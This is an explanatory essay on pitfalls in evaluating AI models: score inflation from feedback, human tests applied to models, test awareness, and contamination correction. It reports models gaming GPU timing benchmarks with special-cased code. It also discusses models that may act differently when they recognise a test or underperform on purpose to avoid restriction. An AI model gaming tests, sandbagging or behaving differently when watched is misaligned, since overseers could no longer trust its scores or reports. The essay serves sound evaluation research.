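Selection becomes more powerful when each attempt builds on the last. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three leading models of the time wrote programs for graphics processors. Software timed each program on a few settings and returned the results. The model then revised the program, and the software kept the revision if it ran faster. The final program was then run once on a setting not used in the search.

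Although nobody asked the models to game the test, 16 of the 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster on the measured settings did not keep the improvement on the new setting. In one task, every measured setting had a parameter d equal to 2. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate, faster routine for d = 2, and its program ran eight times as fast as the original. On the new setting, where d was 3, it ran 10% slower than the original. A program by Gemini 3.1 Pro was 36 times as fast on the measured settings but gave wrong answers on the new one.

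Two of the 16 failures happened because the hardware was already running near its limit on the new setting, not because the models had gamed the test. The other 37 improvements carried over, but some did so only because three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the new setting and the models had written a special code path for it too. When Gallego removed that information and repeated those tasks, the special code paths disappeared.

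Every result that a developer receives reveals a little about the test. Gallego derives a limit on how far this can inflate a score, which grows roughly in proportion to

√(k / N)

where k is the amount of feedback, counted in yes-or-no answers, and N is the number of test cases. Four times as much feedback can double the inflation, and four times as many test cases can halve it.

The proof builds on earlier work, including a 2015 paper in which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a way for leaderboards to reveal less. Their leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by at least a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 1 point, a developer that starts at 60% can see at most 40 new scores, however many versions it submits. This rule makes it hard to climb the leaderboard by exploiting tiny chance differences in scores. It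 also hides small real improvements, and it doesn't stop developers from testing versions privately on a public benchmark.

### Whether the same score means the same thing

A law graduate who passes a bar exam has probably also learned to read a contract and to notice when a client has left something out. The exam doesn't have to test every one of these abilities, because people who have some of them usually have the others. When a model passes, the result is weaker evidence that it has the abilities the exam didn't test.

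*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a human test to a model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. Test makers choose and calibrate their questions using answers from a particular group of people, and the paper argues against assuming that the results hold for anything outside that group.

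They want evaluators to check for measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way for two groups. A simple model of one question is

answer = a + b × trait + noise

where the trait is whatever the test is meant to measure, such as extraversion, and b is how strongly the answer depends on it. If the test is invariant, two candidates with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can estimate a and b separately for people and for models. If the values differ significantly, equal scores don't mean equal amounts of the trait. A weaker version of the requirement asks only that b be the same.

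A model can get average scores like a person's on a personality questionnaire just by repeating the same answer. Suppose a questionnaire asks for ratings of two statements from 1 to 5, "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverses the second rating so that a high score always means extraversion. A model that answers 4 to both gets 4 for the first and 2 for the second, an average of 3. People's average scores on one widely used personality test lie between 2.9 and 3.7, so the model seems to have an ordinary personality.

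Sühr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models' answers to personality questions didn't vary together in the way people's do. In another, models' scores on questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality didn't predict how the models behaved in other tasks. Something similar happens with academic ability. In the economics problems with red herrings, wrong answers and muddled explanations often didn't go together, though an examiner used to students would expect them to.

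But some of the unevenness between models comes from differences in preparation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, model rankings on the two mathematics benchmarks were only moderately correlated before the models had equal practice, with a tau of 0.55. Afterwards, tau was 0.84, and a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores across all 24 benchmarks. Models' abilities may therefore be more strongly correlated than ordinary test results suggest, though this doesn't show that the factor is the same as general ability in people.

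Other researchers want AI evaluation to borrow more from educational testing, which conflicts with the position of Sühr and colleagues less than it seems to. Adaptive tests for models use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, but they can estimate each question's difficulty from other models' answers instead of assuming that what is hard for people is hard for a model. This is close to what Sühr and colleagues ask for. Their objection applies mainly to questions calibrated on people and to calling the result "intelligence" or "personality".

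The difference between an AI model and a student matters less when the conclusion stays close to the tested task. A model that fixes 80 out of 100 software bugs has fixed those 80 whether or not its abilities resemble a programmer's. The difference matters more when someone uses that score to predict how well the model would do the rest of a programmer's job.

### Knowing that it is a test

Most exams measure how well candidates can do when they try, so it helps if candidates know they are being tested. Many safety tests of models are instead meant to show what a model will do in ordinary use, such as whether it would sabotage research it had agreed to help with. A model that knows it is being tested may behave differently, just as a driver who keeps to the speed limit during a driving test may speed when alone.

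The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that if a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, the result may no longer be evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. It distinguishes two sources of suspicion. One is the task itself, because models may rarely get such high-stakes work outside tests. The other is the test environment, which can include details such as files that don't look like those of a real company.

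A model's suspicion that it is being tested may do little harm if the task itself causes it. If real users will give the model the same kinds of task, it will be just as suspicious then, so the test still represents its normal behaviour. Suspicion caused by artificial surroundings is worse because it will be absent in real use. To tell the two apart, the case study compares how often models suspect a test during tests with how often they do so in records of work outside tests.

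Recognizing a test matters less when the test measures ability, since knowing that a mathematics problem comes from a benchmark doesn't solve it. The exception is a model that has a reason to do badly, such as a belief that its developer will restrict it if it proves too capable. Exam boards rarely face this problem because few strong students fail on purpose.

### A candidate that evaluators can copy and reset

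The GRE students in the experiment with lookalike questions did better or worse on a question depending on what they had just answered. Evaluators can avoid this by starting a fresh copy of a model for every question. They can also give it one question in a hundred different wordings without it getting tired or learning from the earlier ones, whereas students would notice the pattern.

Evaluators can also make the model's choice of words more random by raising a setting called temperature. One unusual word may be enough to make the model depart from a solution it has memorised. In the experiment with copies of MATH, Schaeffer and colleagues found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen few copies or none, but cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell more on problems with long solutions than on those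 with short ones. This would be an easy check for memorisation if it also worked on large models, but some developers don't let outsiders change the temperature.

The biggest advantage of testing a model rather than a student is that a developer can train the same model twice, with and without the suspect data, whereas a school cannot educate the same student again without last year's exam paper. The Hubble project trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included test questions, so the difference between their scores directly measures how much training on the questions raised the score.

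Retraining a model without the test questions also takes a lot of computing. Soofi S was trained on the GPQA questions in a stage that used about a quarter of its training text. If processor time was proportional to the amount of text, repeating that stage without the questions would take roughly 60,000 hours of it, compared with 253,000 for the whole model.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose a cheaper approach. The developer deliberately adds some test questions to the training data and records how often each one appears. Those questions show what memorisation looks like in that particular model, for example how high a probability it gives to text it has seen. The developer can then estimate how likely it is that the model has memorised each of the other questions, and correct the score:

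corrected score = average of [p × q + (1 − p) × y]

For each question, p is the probability that the model has memorised it, y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability that it would have answered correctly without having seen the question.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. The model has memorised 30 and gets them all right, and it gets 42 of the other 70 right, so its raw score is 72%. Dropping the memorised questions gives 42 out of 70, or 60%. But if those 30 were unusually hard, dropping them makes the test too easy. If the model would have got 12 of them right without memorising them, the correct score is (42 + 12)/100, or 54%.

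When Wei and colleagues tried this on Hubble models, the detectors needed only about ten added questions to work, and often worked on other benchmarks too. They almost perfectly distinguished new questions from those the model had seen 64 times or more, but did little better than guessing on questions it had seen once. Estimating q took much more data than detecting memorisation.

A developer has to plan for this before training starts and be willing to report the lower score. The Hubble project also inserted its test questions directly, so the same detectors might miss paraphrases and translations like those in Soofi S's training data.
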